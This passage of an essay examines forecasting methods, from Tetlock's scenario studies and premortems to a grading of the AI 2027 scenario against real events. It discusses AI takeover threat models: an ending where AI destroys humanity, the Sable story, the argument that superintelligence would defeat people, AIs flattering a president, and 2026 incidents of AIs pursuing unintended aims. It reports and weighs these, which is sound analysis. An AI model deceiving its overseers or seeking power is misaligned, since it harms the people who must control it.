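The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the impossible totals, because it depends on how a few events turned out, while probabilities that add up to 209% are wrong whatever happens. In Quebec's October 1995 referendum, the separatists lost by 49.4 to 50.6 per cent. If about 27,000 of the 4.7 million voters had switched sides, a fox who had talked herself into a 44% chance of a break-up might have looked wise.

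Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found a similar effect in 2001, when they asked experts about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Experts who first thought through various ways the crisis could have ended in war judged that war had been more likely, and foxes were again more affected. In this case the change may have partly corrected hindsight bias, which makes the peaceful ending look more inevitable than it was. But nobody knows how likely war was, so nobody can tell whether the experts' estimates became more accurate.

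### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Over several years, its volunteers made more than a million forecasts about over 500 events, according to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*. The study by Mellers and colleagues discussed earlier also included a randomised trial of scenario training.

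In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. They also assigned each forecaster to work alone, alone while seeing others' forecasts, or in a team. The study compares the nine resulting groups, which averaged 177 people. Each course took about 45 minutes, and forecasters could review it during the year.

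In the scenario course, forecasters learned to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees, which show how one event could lead to several others. They practised questioning their assumptions, identifying the main causes, and setting out a plausible best and worst case. They also learned to avoid overpredicting change, writing scenarios that contradict themselves, and giving a complete set of outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

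The probability course put more emphasis on data. Forecasters learned to look up base rates, average several independent estimates, use existing models and polls, and watch for overconfidence.

The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better, for forecasts made at different stages of a question's life.

| Forecasters | Stage | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
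| Alone | First week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone | Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone | Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | First week | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Last week | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| In teams | First week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams | Middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
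| In teams | Last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with none, by a margin that chance would rarely produce, but the gain was small. For people working alone in the first week, the training helped roughly as much as always giving 55% instead of 53% to the correct answer on yes-or-no questions. That change would improve the score from 0.44 to about 0.41, on a scale where lower is better and giving 50% to each answer scores 0.50.

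Scenario training also helped mostly in the first week. Averaged across the three kinds of forecaster, it improved scores by 0.04 that week and by less than 0.01 afterward, while probability training improved them by about 0.06 and then 0.04. Perhaps imagining possibilities helps most before much news has arrived. Differences this small could also be partly chance, because Mellers and colleagues tested whether training as a whole helped at each stage but didn't test scenario training separately.

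It is also uncertain whether probability training was better than scenario training. It had a modest advantage across all the forecasters, but when the project's researchers later looked at 384 people who had each answered more than 30 questions that year, the two courses did about equally well. Scores were 11% better after scenario training and 10% better after probability training than with no training.

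The project ran for three more years, but the researchers merged the two courses after the first year, so the later results can't show the effect of either one alone. Forecasters who took the combined course, or the expanded versions that followed, scored 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained ones in years two, three and four. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Those who said they had compared the event with similar past cases tended to be more accurate. A group of principles about politics, which included watching for wild cards, showed no such benefit. But forecasters chose which principles to mention, and they may have thought about wild cards mainly on the hardest questions.

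Training could not help much when something improbable happened. On 1 September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question and untrained individuals 1.31 (lower is better), equivalent to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. The trained teams did worse, but one surprise doesn't show that their estimate was less reasonable.

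### Why the two results can both be true

Tetlock's experts produced many stories and had no limit on the total probability until the end. By then their sense of what was likely had already changed, and dividing each probability by the total could not restore it. The trained forecasters in the tournament learned about the limits before they made any forecasts, and their course warned them against giving change too high a probability. That warning matters because it is much easier to tell stories about change, such as the many dramatic ways Canada could break up, than about things carrying on as before.

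The two groups also used their scenarios differently. The Canadian exercise required a probability for every branch, so each branch was another chance to overestimate. Forecasters in the tournament could imagine as many futures as they liked, but on most questions they entered only the probability that the event would happen. The website assigned the remaining probability to the event not happening, so their totals could not reach 158%.

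This explanation is plausible, but the studies differed in other ways too. The tournament scored 85 questions in its first year, most of them settled within months, while the scenario exercises concerned two countries over a longer period. Nobody appears to have tested the explanation directly by randomly assigning people to take the scenario course with or without its warnings.

Even with the warnings, we can learn little about catastrophes from the trial, because forecasters judged only events in the near future, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of the year.

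### Wider ranges and better estimates

Scenario planners usually say they are not trying to predict anything. In the best-known success story, Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Royal Dutch Shell wrote scenarios in the early 1970s in which oil-producing countries restricted supply, and Shell's managers were less surprised than their competitors when prices soared in 1973. Wack's team wanted to prepare managers for several futures. In Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Peter Scoblic, who studies how organisations think about the future, complains that some colleagues go further and talk as if the future were "wide open" and nothing could be known about it. He considers this the reverse of the mistake made in the 1950s by people who thought a good enough model could predict everything.

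Scenario exercises can affect how uncertain people feel even when the planner avoids probabilities. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which people gave a range for an uncertain quantity, worked through several scenarios, and then gave a new range, which tended to be wider. Schoemaker argued that scenarios offset one bias with another. People are usually overconfident, but a detailed story makes an unusual outcome seem believable, so they widen their range to include it.

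Wider ranges are often an improvement, because when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the true answer, the answer typically falls outside far more than 10% of the time. But widening a range does not move its centre closer to the true answer, and a range can be too wide to be useful. A range of $1 to $1,000 would almost certainly contain next year's oil price, but it would be useless to an airline.

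A common score for 90% ranges penalizes both width and misses. It adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the answer falls outside it, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster predicts an oil price between $60 and $80. If the price falls inside that range, she scores 20, but if it reaches $95, she scores 20 + 20 × 15 = 320. After a scenario exercise, she widens her range to between $40 and $120, which scores 80 in either case. If her narrow ranges miss by $15 one time in five, they also average 80, so the exercise improves her score only if they miss more often than that.

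Reading scenarios can also make people more confident without making them better informed. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek gave people scenarios before asking for forecasts. Those who read scenarios became more confident whether the scenarios agreed or conflicted, but only conflicting scenarios led people to give wider ranges. A planner who asks participants how confident they feel after an exercise may therefore be reassured without learning how well they can predict.

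The content of a scenario also affects what experts recommend. In a 2015 study of transport planners, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues found that scenario exercises did not generally reduce overconfidence. Experts tended to favour an investment more after a scenario in which it would be useful and less after one in which it would not. Carroll's students similarly came to expect the election result they had imagined. But the planners also came to prefer options that left room to change course, which is sensible under uncertainty even when forecasts have not improved.

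To make scenarios testable, Scoblic and Tetlock proposed in 2020 that planners identify early signs of each future and ask forecasters how likely those signs are. For a scenario of war over Taiwan, one question might be whether China will board a foreign merchant ship in the strait within the next six months. Researchers can score the answers quickly, but to learn about the war itself, they must still judge how closely it is connected to the early signs.

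### The premortem

A premortem applies the same kind of imagination to a team's own plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article for *Harvard Business Review*. Before work begins, the leader tells the team to assume that the project has failed disastrously. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then everyone takes turns reading theirs out. The team then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. People who would normally keep quiet about a colleague's favourite project can speak up, because the leader has asked them to find faults.

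In research from 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked participants to explain events, which they presented as either past or future and as either certain or uncertain. They examined how many reasons people gave and what kind, but they had no record of what had really caused the events, so they could not check whether the reasons were correct. Klein nevertheless wrote that, according to this research, imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Many later descriptions of the premortem repeat this figure.

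People who treated an outcome as certain gave more reasons for it than people who treated it as uncertain, and more of their reasons described specific actions and incidents. Whether the event was set in the past or the future made little difference. Being told to assume that a project has definitely failed may therefore matter more than pretending to look back on the failure from a later date.

More reasons help a team only if some of them are real weaknesses it would otherwise have missed. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins compared methods by asking 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Klein hoped for lower confidence, but the plan was never tested in an epidemic, so the experiment can't show whether people had been overconfident.

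Anything that makes the planners of a large project more pessimistic about its budget will probably make their forecasts more accurate. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported in 2002 that nearly nine in ten of a sample of 258 transport projects had cost more than planned. By Koehler's account of imagination, though, assuming that something has happened makes it seem more likely whether or not it is. There is no comparable record to show whether forecasts of the end of civilisation tend to be too high or too low.

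Citing Tetlock's Canadian exercise, Collins warns that premortems might confuse open-minded people and leave stubborn ones unchanged. The warning applies mainly to teams that use a premortem to estimate the chance of failure. A team that uses it only to find weaknesses doesn't need to put a probability on each one. If someone points out that the project's only backup generator is in the basement and the river floods every spring, the team can move the generator without agreeing on the odds.

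### Role-playing games

In a role-playing exercise, participants act for governments, companies or other groups and respond to one another's decisions. Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. This limits anyone writing a scenario alone, but opposing players can supply some of the missing possibilities because they pursue their own aims.

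There is some evidence that role-playing can improve forecasts. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green described six real conflicts to participants, including one in which artists occupied a museum. The participants did not know how the conflicts had ended, and chose from a short list the decision they thought most likely.

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
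| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-playing | 158 | 64% |

The 158 role-playing forecasts came from 933 participants, about six per forecast. Each group acted out a conflict, and Green treated its decision as its forecast. These forecasts were much more accurate than those of game theorists, who specialise in analysing conflict. But all 158 covered only six conflicts, so a different choice of conflicts could have given a very different result.

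Green's method could also produce rough probabilities. If 100 groups acted out the museum occupation and 60 negotiated a settlement, a forecaster might start with a 60% chance of one. The accuracy of that estimate would depend on how closely the players resembled the real artists and officials. Green could check the method's accuracy only because the conflicts were over.

Most games about catastrophes don't allow such a check. From January to August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which a new strain of flu spread from China to the United States. Officials discovered that they did not know which agency was in charge, that the country was short of protective equipment, and that states had trouble getting the supplies they asked for. Discovering these problems did not ensure that anyone would fix them in time, and all of them reappeared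 a few months later with COVID-19. The exercise also could not show how likely a pandemic was, because the organisers had built one into the scenario.

The best-documented exercise of this kind on AI is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. They decide what research to fund, what to keep secret and whether to cooperate, and facilitators work out the consequences. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what facilitators had learned from 43 games over four years. Teams often ended up racing to develop more powerful systems. They also negotiated international agreements, but these were hard to keep in force. Cybersecurity often mattered a lot because rivals could steal one another's work.

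Patterns like these can alert players to causes they had not considered. A player who assumed that the leading company would have time for safety testing may realise, after another team steals her model, that the company could lose its lead suddenly. Players also learn how pressure affects their own choices, which is hard to learn from reading about a race.

But the share of games that end badly depends on the game's rules, so it is not the probability that AI development will end badly. Suppose 30 of the 43 games (70%) had ended in catastrophe. If the designers then made theft harder or let players do safety research with fewer resources, perhaps only 15 would end that way, even though nothing in the real world had changed. Playing thousands more games would reduce the effect of luck, but it would only show more precisely how often the game ends in catastrophe under a given set of rules.

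Volunteers playing an AI strategy game for an afternoon may also take risks that a head of government would not, because nobody dies if they lose. Facilitators need to keep the game interesting, which discourages long uneventful periods even when those would be realistic. The lessons from Intelligence Rising rest on what facilitators noticed and remembered, so they may overrepresent dramatic collapses, which are easier to remember than quiet successes.

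## How accurate have detailed AI scenarios been?

A written scenario with dates in it can be checked against events, unlike the ending of a strategy game. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote one about AI, and four years later he led the team that published *AI 2027*. Enough time has passed to compare much of both scenarios with what happened.

### Thirteen predictions from 2021

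Kokotajlo (2021) pointed out in *What 2026 looks like* that most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events run forwards. He therefore wrote a history of 2022, wrote 2023 on the assumption that this history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He fully expected events to depart from the story quickly.

In 2026 Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo. The table draws on their conversation, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). It also uses dates from *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, Kokotajlo's later co-author.

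| Year in the essay | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Training a leading model costs over $100 million, and revenue covers it | True |
| 2024 | The United States restricts chip exports to China | True, but in 2022 |
| 2024 | Nobody trains substantially bigger models | False |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases | False |
| 2024–26 | AI propaganda becomes widespread and effective | Unclear, probably false |
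| 2026 | Political groups use entirely separate technology | False |
| 2025 | Developers let models work longer on each answer instead of making them bigger | Mostly true |
| 2025 | Useful AI agents emerge from training on games such as Diplomacy | Half true: agents came from training on maths, code and web research |
| 2025 | Safety researchers tempt AIs to behave treacherously and argue over the results | True |
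| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | True |
| 2026 | AI assistants come into their own | True |
| 2026 | Assistants play video games with their users | False |
| 2026 | AI has not yet raised economic growth | Apparently true |

Six of the thirteen claims came true more or less as written, and the chip restrictions came earlier than predicted. Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately admitted that this was an exaggeration. But this count means little unless we know how surprising each claim was in 2021. The essay appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, and Collier remembers few people predicting such expensive and profitable models, but nobody recorded what other forecasters would have said about the thirteen claims.

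Kokotajlo was most accurate about what engineers would do next with language models. He reasoned that a model trained to predict text could learn to write it, then to write notes to itself while working on a problem, and then to work in groups whose members check one another. He was less accurate about politics and factories. He expected technology companies to use AI to push their political views, and their opponents to build a separate internet, but many companies stopped taking sides so openly or changed sides. He also expected chip factories to open sooner than they did. It is hard to judge how well propaganda works, because only the people running bot farms and the platforms they use have good data on it.

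People also remember this essay because it did well. If twenty people had each published a scenario with a 5% chance of matching events this closely by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *AI 2027* is a fairer test, because people were arguing about it before anyone knew how accurate it would be.

### Why 2027?

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) drew on trends, war games, expert comments and experience at OpenAI to write *AI 2027*. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. In separate papers they made specific estimates, such as when AI would match the best human programmers.

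In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. AI takes over the company's coding early in 2027, and by the end of the year it far exceeds human ability in general. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races ahead and AI destroys humanity, and in the other, the company slows down and people survive.

The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this to happen, but they did not think it was more likely than not to happen by then. For example, a forecaster might give 5% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spread the other 50% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median, the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, is the end of 2029.

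Their medians were later than the story's dates, by varying amounts. For an AI that could replace the best programmers, their model gave a median of December 2028, but Eli Lifland, one of the authors, preferred 2030. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of the team put the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning about a one in five chance that progress would be faster. FutureSearch (2025), a company that helped write the timeline forecast, expected such an AI to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Progress somewhat slower than the story would therefore match what most of its authors expected.

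### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario begins in April 2025 and reaches automated coding about 21 months later, around the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, for example, automated coding would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027.

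| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how the AI Futures Project combined its results. It sorted 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, but a simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the team considered less informative than what AI could do. Averaging by category lowered the score, but the team was still grading its own scenario. It chose which claims to grade and used its own judgment for those it could not measure. One reader asked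 which American company was supposed to be ahead by 0 to 2 months, since the team had not named one.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In comments on an assessment by the newsletter Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that the low grade came mostly from revising their estimate of the starting point. Suppose they had estimated that AI was speeding up research by 30% in April 2025 and would reach 60% by the end of the year, but now believe the true figures were 5% and 35%. The speed-up grew by 30 percentage points, as they expected. But measured from the original starting point of 30%, it has covered only 5 of the 30 points, or 17%.

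A note added to the grading in July 2026 gives the overall pace as "more like 75%". In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The figure rose partly because they dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, on which the scenario had done badly.

The August update also lists mistakes in the story. The story had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but there was no sign that it had done so. The largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, at least as measured by the survey the authors had chosen. The story was more accurate about Chinese technology, which it put about six months behind America's. A later analysis found a gap of about seven months.

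### A surprise in November

The newest evidence suggests one part of the scenario may have been too slow. On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an investigation for which four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in previous years, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

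From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They now think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

This was also a forecasting failure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their dates had moved back and forth before that too. During 2025 their estimates moved to later dates, and the AI critic Gary Marcus then declared the scenario dead in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, writing that even Kokotajlo now doubted that human-level AI would come this decade. But in April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported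 that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The November figure is still uncertain. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it would help competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that progress is accelerating but puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

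Nobody outside the project appears to have graded the whole scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calls it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but takes the 70 to 90% figure from the project's own grading. He checked the revenue forecast himself. In the story, the largest AI company has annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion.

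### The model behind the dates

The most detailed criticism came from a physicist who writes under the name titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal examined the calculation of when AI would match the best programmers. It relied on how long a task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

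4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

In the model, the length of task AI can complete therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether it is now an hour or a second. titotal argued that the authors had little evidence for such a curve, and that a graph they had shared did not match their model.

The forecasters admitted the error in the graph and revised the model. When they later graded the scenario, they found that task length had grown in 2025 at 104% of the pace in a typical model run that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 66% of the pace on the mistaken graph. They still defended the idea that growth could accelerate, because an AI that can handle a month's work may need few new skills to handle two months' work.

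By August 2026 the AI Futures Project said that relying on task length had "huge weaknesses", partly because different assumptions about the curve can give vastly different dates. The team added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue. All three gave similar dates for automated coding, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards results they already believed. Despite the similar dates, they were unprepared for METR's report three months later.

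An earlier forecast shows how much can depend on one input. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra built an elaborate model of when AI would transform the world. A retrospective by Alexander, which a reader quotes in the comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that she had been close on spending and on the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the rate she assumed compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and the true rate to a 243-fold one.

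### False precision and the second half of the story

Other critics object to the storytelling. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus quotes a passage about a troubled president who suspects the AIs of flattering him, and compares it to a thriller. A month-by-month story can make a forecast seem better founded than it is, and the conjunction fallacy suggests that many readers won't see the extra detail as making the forecast less likely.

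In his conversation with Collier, Kokotajlo agreed that a full story is much less likely to come true than a few specific claims. He regards scenarios as an addition to ordinary forecasting. He said that an author who writes out each step can find that an idea is less plausible than it seemed, because the holes in the plot can't be fixed, or that a dismissed idea makes sense. He also thinks that people who argue about "fast" and "slow" progress often misunderstand one another until each describes what they expect to happen.

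The detail made the scenario much easier to check, since nobody could have graded a prediction that "AI will advance rapidly". But it also seems to have misled readers about the date. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's front page "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they did not know when human-level AI would arrive and that 2027 had only been the year they thought most likely.

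A reader of Second Thoughts made a different objection, that *AI 2027* tells two stories. AI improves at roughly its past pace until early 2027, and then it suddenly takes over most office work. Being right about the first story does not show that the second will follow. Second Thoughts had argued that people who expect explosive progress and those who doubt it would make much the same predictions until AI reached human level. Lifland disagreed, and expected plenty of evidence before then, although people would need to interpret it carefully. METR's finding that AI is speeding up its own development is such evidence, if it holds up.

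The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks other evidence points the opposite way. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. The messy research tasks that AI could complete were much shorter than the scenario implied. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew far more slowly than in the scenario.

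Naam and METR may both be right, because they studied different companies and measured different things. AI could be helping researchers improve test scores twice as fast without being able to finish long projects alone. Kokotajlo had answered similar doubts earlier in the year by pointing to AI companies' revenue, which had exceeded the scenario's projection. He considered revenue a fairly direct sign of real usefulness. It is a less direct sign that AI can do research unsupervised, since customers also pay for help with small tasks.

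### Forecasters who did not write a story

Most groups that forecast AI without writing a scenario expected slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) and subject experts debated long-term dangers and answered some near-term questions, including whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

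The institute's more recent panel made the same kind of mistake. Todd, who is a member, compared some of its forecasts with results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Mostly below 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Mostly below 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
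| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. Todd scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's, and he chose which questions to discuss.

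In 2020, forecasters on the site Metaculus collectively expected the first general AI system in about fifty years. By 2025, they expected it in less than ten. The question is still open, so we can't score either forecast yet, but if the later one is roughly right, the earlier one was decades too late.

Forecasters without a scenario sometimes overestimated AI progress. In an AI Digest survey about 2025, respondents predicted a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the actual score was 81%. But they predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue. *AI 2027* also overestimated the benchmark score but came much closer on OpenAI's revenue.

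Hit rates from different forecasters are hard to compare. The annual State of AI Report includes about ten predictions for the following year, without a story connecting them. By 2026, the report had graded 69 of its predictions, of which 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. Its 48% fully correct is about the same as Kokotajlo's six out of thirteen. But he was predicting up to five years ahead, and anyone can raise their hit rate by making safer predictions.

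### Did the stories help?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected fast progress before they wrote *AI 2027*, and progress was fast. That alone could explain why they did better than the panels. Test scores, revenue and task length tend to rise together when AI improves quickly, so someone who is right about the overall speed will look right on many measures at once. Fifteen successful predictions of this kind are much weaker evidence of skill than fifteen unrelated ones.

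Todd also outperformed most of the panel, without using a scenario. He thinks his early forecasts were too low because he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, unsure whether the faster one would last. Extending the faster trend would have given more accurate forecasts. The heads of AI companies were also more accurate than the panels, but they have commercial reasons to predict fast progress whatever the evidence. If AI progress had stalled in 2025, the most cautious forecasters would now have the best record.

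Differences in prior beliefs also show up among people who answer the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, in the AI Digest survey, those who expected human-level AI sooner also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. FutureSearch worked on the *AI 2027* timeline forecast but still expected a much longer wait.

The scenarios may have helped in a different way, by raising questions. Kokotajlo told Collier that he only thought to ask how chatbots would talk about their own feelings because he had reached that point in the story. He predicted that companies would first train chatbots to deny having feelings and that the denials would not last, and he thinks he was at least partly right. No panel could have forecast this if nobody had thought to ask the question. But one example, chosen by Kokotajlo himself, can't show that writing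 stories is a better source of questions than discussion or reading.

A scenario can also go wrong in ways that a list of trends can't. Extending a trend in computing power doesn't require predicting what the Chinese government will do, but writing a scenario like *AI 2027* does. Its prediction was wrong, as were several that Kokotajlo made about American politics in 2021. These failures matter for forecasts of catastrophe, because whether powerful AI leads to disaster depends partly on how governments and companies respond to it.

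### Predicting the ending without the path

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a forecaster can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. They note that nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Similarly, a person playing Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can expect to lose. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose to a superintelligent AI for the same reason. Their book includes a detailed story in which an AI called Sable wipes out humanity, but they say only the ending is a prediction.

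Chess also shows what such a prediction requires. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 800 points below her opponent should score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(800/400)) = 1/101,

or about 1%, whatever opening she chooses. We can trust this because people have played enormous numbers of rated games, and because we know that the opponent is trying to win. Nobody has any record of contests with a superintelligence, and whether it would be humanity's opponent is the main point in dispute. Someone can accept that a hostile superintelligence would win and still doubt that developers will build a hostile one.

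Collier, reviewing the book for *Asterisk* in 2025, objected that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to rely on a sudden leap in AI's abilities but hardly argue for one. If AI improves gradually, developers can find faults in weaker systems and learn to correct them before the systems become dangerous. The philosopher William MacAskill raised a similar objection. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their argument doesn't need a sudden leap. They say that even if progress is gradual, there will be a first system strong enough to defeat humanity. Methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on that one, and there would be no second attempt.

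If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the mistakes in *AI 2027* are almost no evidence of whether AI will destroy humanity. China's failure to merge its AI projects on schedule does not make a takeover less likely. By the same reasoning, the scenario's successes do not support their conclusion either. More relevant evidence would show whether AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend, as some appeared to do in the incidents of 2026.

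*AI 2027* has one ending in which humanity dies and one in which it survives. Both follow the same events until late 2027, so nothing measured in 2025 or 2026 can favour one over the other. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the typical superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the typical expert put it at 3%. Participants' accuracy on near-term questions had little relationship to how much long-term risk they saw, so the near-term results also do little to show which estimate is better.

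The record of *AI 2027* matters to someone who thinks fast progress is dangerous. Suppose she gives fast progress a 40% chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 2%, or about 13%. If she concludes from the record that fast progress is 90% likely, her estimate should rise to about 27%. But the record gives her no reason to change the 30%, which is the number she and a sceptic are most likely to disagree about.

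## What should people do when they judge a danger likely but do not feel it?

A forecaster who can't check her estimate of a catastrophe against any record can still ask how she expects that estimate to change. Carlsmith did this in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, where he admitted that the danger did not feel real to him. He had noticed that many people became much more worried each time a company released a better AI system. That reaction makes sense if the system surprised them, but Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, and the latest ones still shook him when he tried them.

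Something similar happened in April 2023, when researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated village, where they held a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself after seeing it, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such simulated worlds were coming and he had not doubted it. He concluded that if people can predict both what AI will soon do and how worried they will be when they see it, they should already be that worried.

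### The expected-evidence rule

Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance and is waiting for some evidence, such as safety tests of the next big model. The catastrophe could follow either worrying results or reassuring ones, so its probability is the sum of two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(worrying) × P(catastrophe, given worrying) + P(reassuring) × P(catastrophe, given reassuring).

Once she has seen the results, her estimate should be one of the two conditional probabilities. This implies the expected-evidence rule, which says that today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each is.

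Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the results will raise her estimate to 30%. Even if reassuring results would lower it to zero, the average of her possible later estimates is 0.8 × 30%, or 24%, so she can't consistently say 10% today.

Suppose instead she thinks her estimate has an 80% chance of rising to 12% and a 20% chance of falling to 2%. The average is 9.6% + 0.4%, or 10%. She can predict that she will probably become more worried, but her current estimate is still consistent because the unlikely large fall balances the likely small rise. The rule only forbids her to expect a change on average.

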